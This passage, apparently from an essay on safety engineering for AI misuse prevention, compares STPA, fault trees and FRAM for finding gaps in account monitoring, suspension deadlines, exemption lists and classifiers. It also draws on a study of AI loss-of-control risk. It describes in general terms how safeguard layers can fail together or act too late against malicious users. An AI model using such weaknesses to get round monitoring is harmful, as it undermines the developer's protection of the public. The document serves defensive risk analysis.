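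The last step of STPA is to ask why the command came too late. Perhaps the developer set the three-day deadline when it was worried only about biological weapons, where an attacker needs weeks of help, and kept it when it extended monitoring to cyberattacks. The developer has to shorten the deadline, or restrict the account automatically while the account waits for review. A more accurate monitor or a more careful analyst wouldn't fix the delay.

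A fault tree could have included this if the analyst had written the basic event as "monitoring doesn't stop the user in time". Fault tree analysts have called a correct action at the wrong moment a "command fault" since at least 1981. But STPA requires the analyst to ask about timing for every command, whereas a fault tree analyst has to think of it unprompted.

STPA's supporters have some evidence that these questions are worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned reliability, however, and involved no attackers. Mylius's own demonstration finds human and organisational causes as well as technical ones, but he doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them.

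### A study that set fault trees aside

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considered fault trees for a different problem and rejected them for two reasons. Fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts, so they can miss dangers that come from interactions between working parts. They also assume an identifiable triggering event, which may not exist when people lose control of a system gradually.

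The late suspension shows that the first reason applies to misuse too. The second reason is weaker here, because "a malicious user gets sustained dangerous help" is a fairly clear event, even if it takes weeks. The study notes that analysts have quantified the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for which decades of records exist, but that no such records exist for the problem it examines.

Besides STPA, the study used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for harm from ordinary variation in how people work. In one pattern it describes, a single policy function sets the rules for several other functions, and many small, reasonable adjustments weaken all of them together. A misuse team might raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, exempt a few more good customers and give reviewers an extra day when the queue grows. Three probabilities in last year's fault tree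 would then be too low, for related reasons, even though nothing had failed and nobody had broken a rule.

Neither method solves the problem of attackers who adapt. FRAM assumes that people are doing their best in imperfect conditions, and the study warns that this assumption doesn't hold if something is deliberately working against the controls. STPA defines an unsafe control action by what would happen in the worst-case environment. This allows for a determined attacker in much the same way as setting F to 1 does, but it doesn't predict which route the attacker will choose.

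The study doesn't rank the hazards it found, because a ranking would need incident histories and workload figures that developers don't publish. It also doesn't include a fault tree of the same system, so it can't show how many of its findings a fault tree would have missed.

### What each method finds

Fault trees work best on dependencies that somebody already knows about. If a developer knows that one exemption list feeds vetting, the classifier and monitoring, reducing the tree shows that a wrong entry is enough to defeat all three. STPA would probably also find the wrong entry, as an unsafe version of the command "grant an exemption", but it would be one item in a long list. Mylius's demonstration has control actions numbered up to at least 24, with several unsafe versions of each. STPA has no step for singling out the one-member cut set or calculating how much removing it would reduce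 the risk.

STPA is better at finding events that are missing from the tree, such as a deadline that is too long or a suspension from which the attacker learns something. But its results depend on the analyst's judgement. According to the systems-thinking study, different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. The same is true of fault trees, and neither method can measure how often two layers miss the same attack.

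Experience in aviation supports using both. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute all the failures to engineers not properly checking whether the requirements covered every hazard. This favours methods like STPA, in which analysts question what each part is supposed to do.

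But Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers didn't guard against a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow. The rule for civil aircraft is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. A fault tree that included the sensor and the flight-control software it fed would have had a good chance of showing the violation.

A misuse team should first use STPA's questions to look for missing events, then add them to the fault tree, using the same name wherever an event recurs, and calculate the tree for each class of attacker. The team should then ask what each class would do after the proposed improvement, and calculate again. In the worked example, recalculating would keep the developer from making a second tenfold improvement in exemptions, which would lower an ordinary attacker's best chance of success only from 0.5% to 0.4%.
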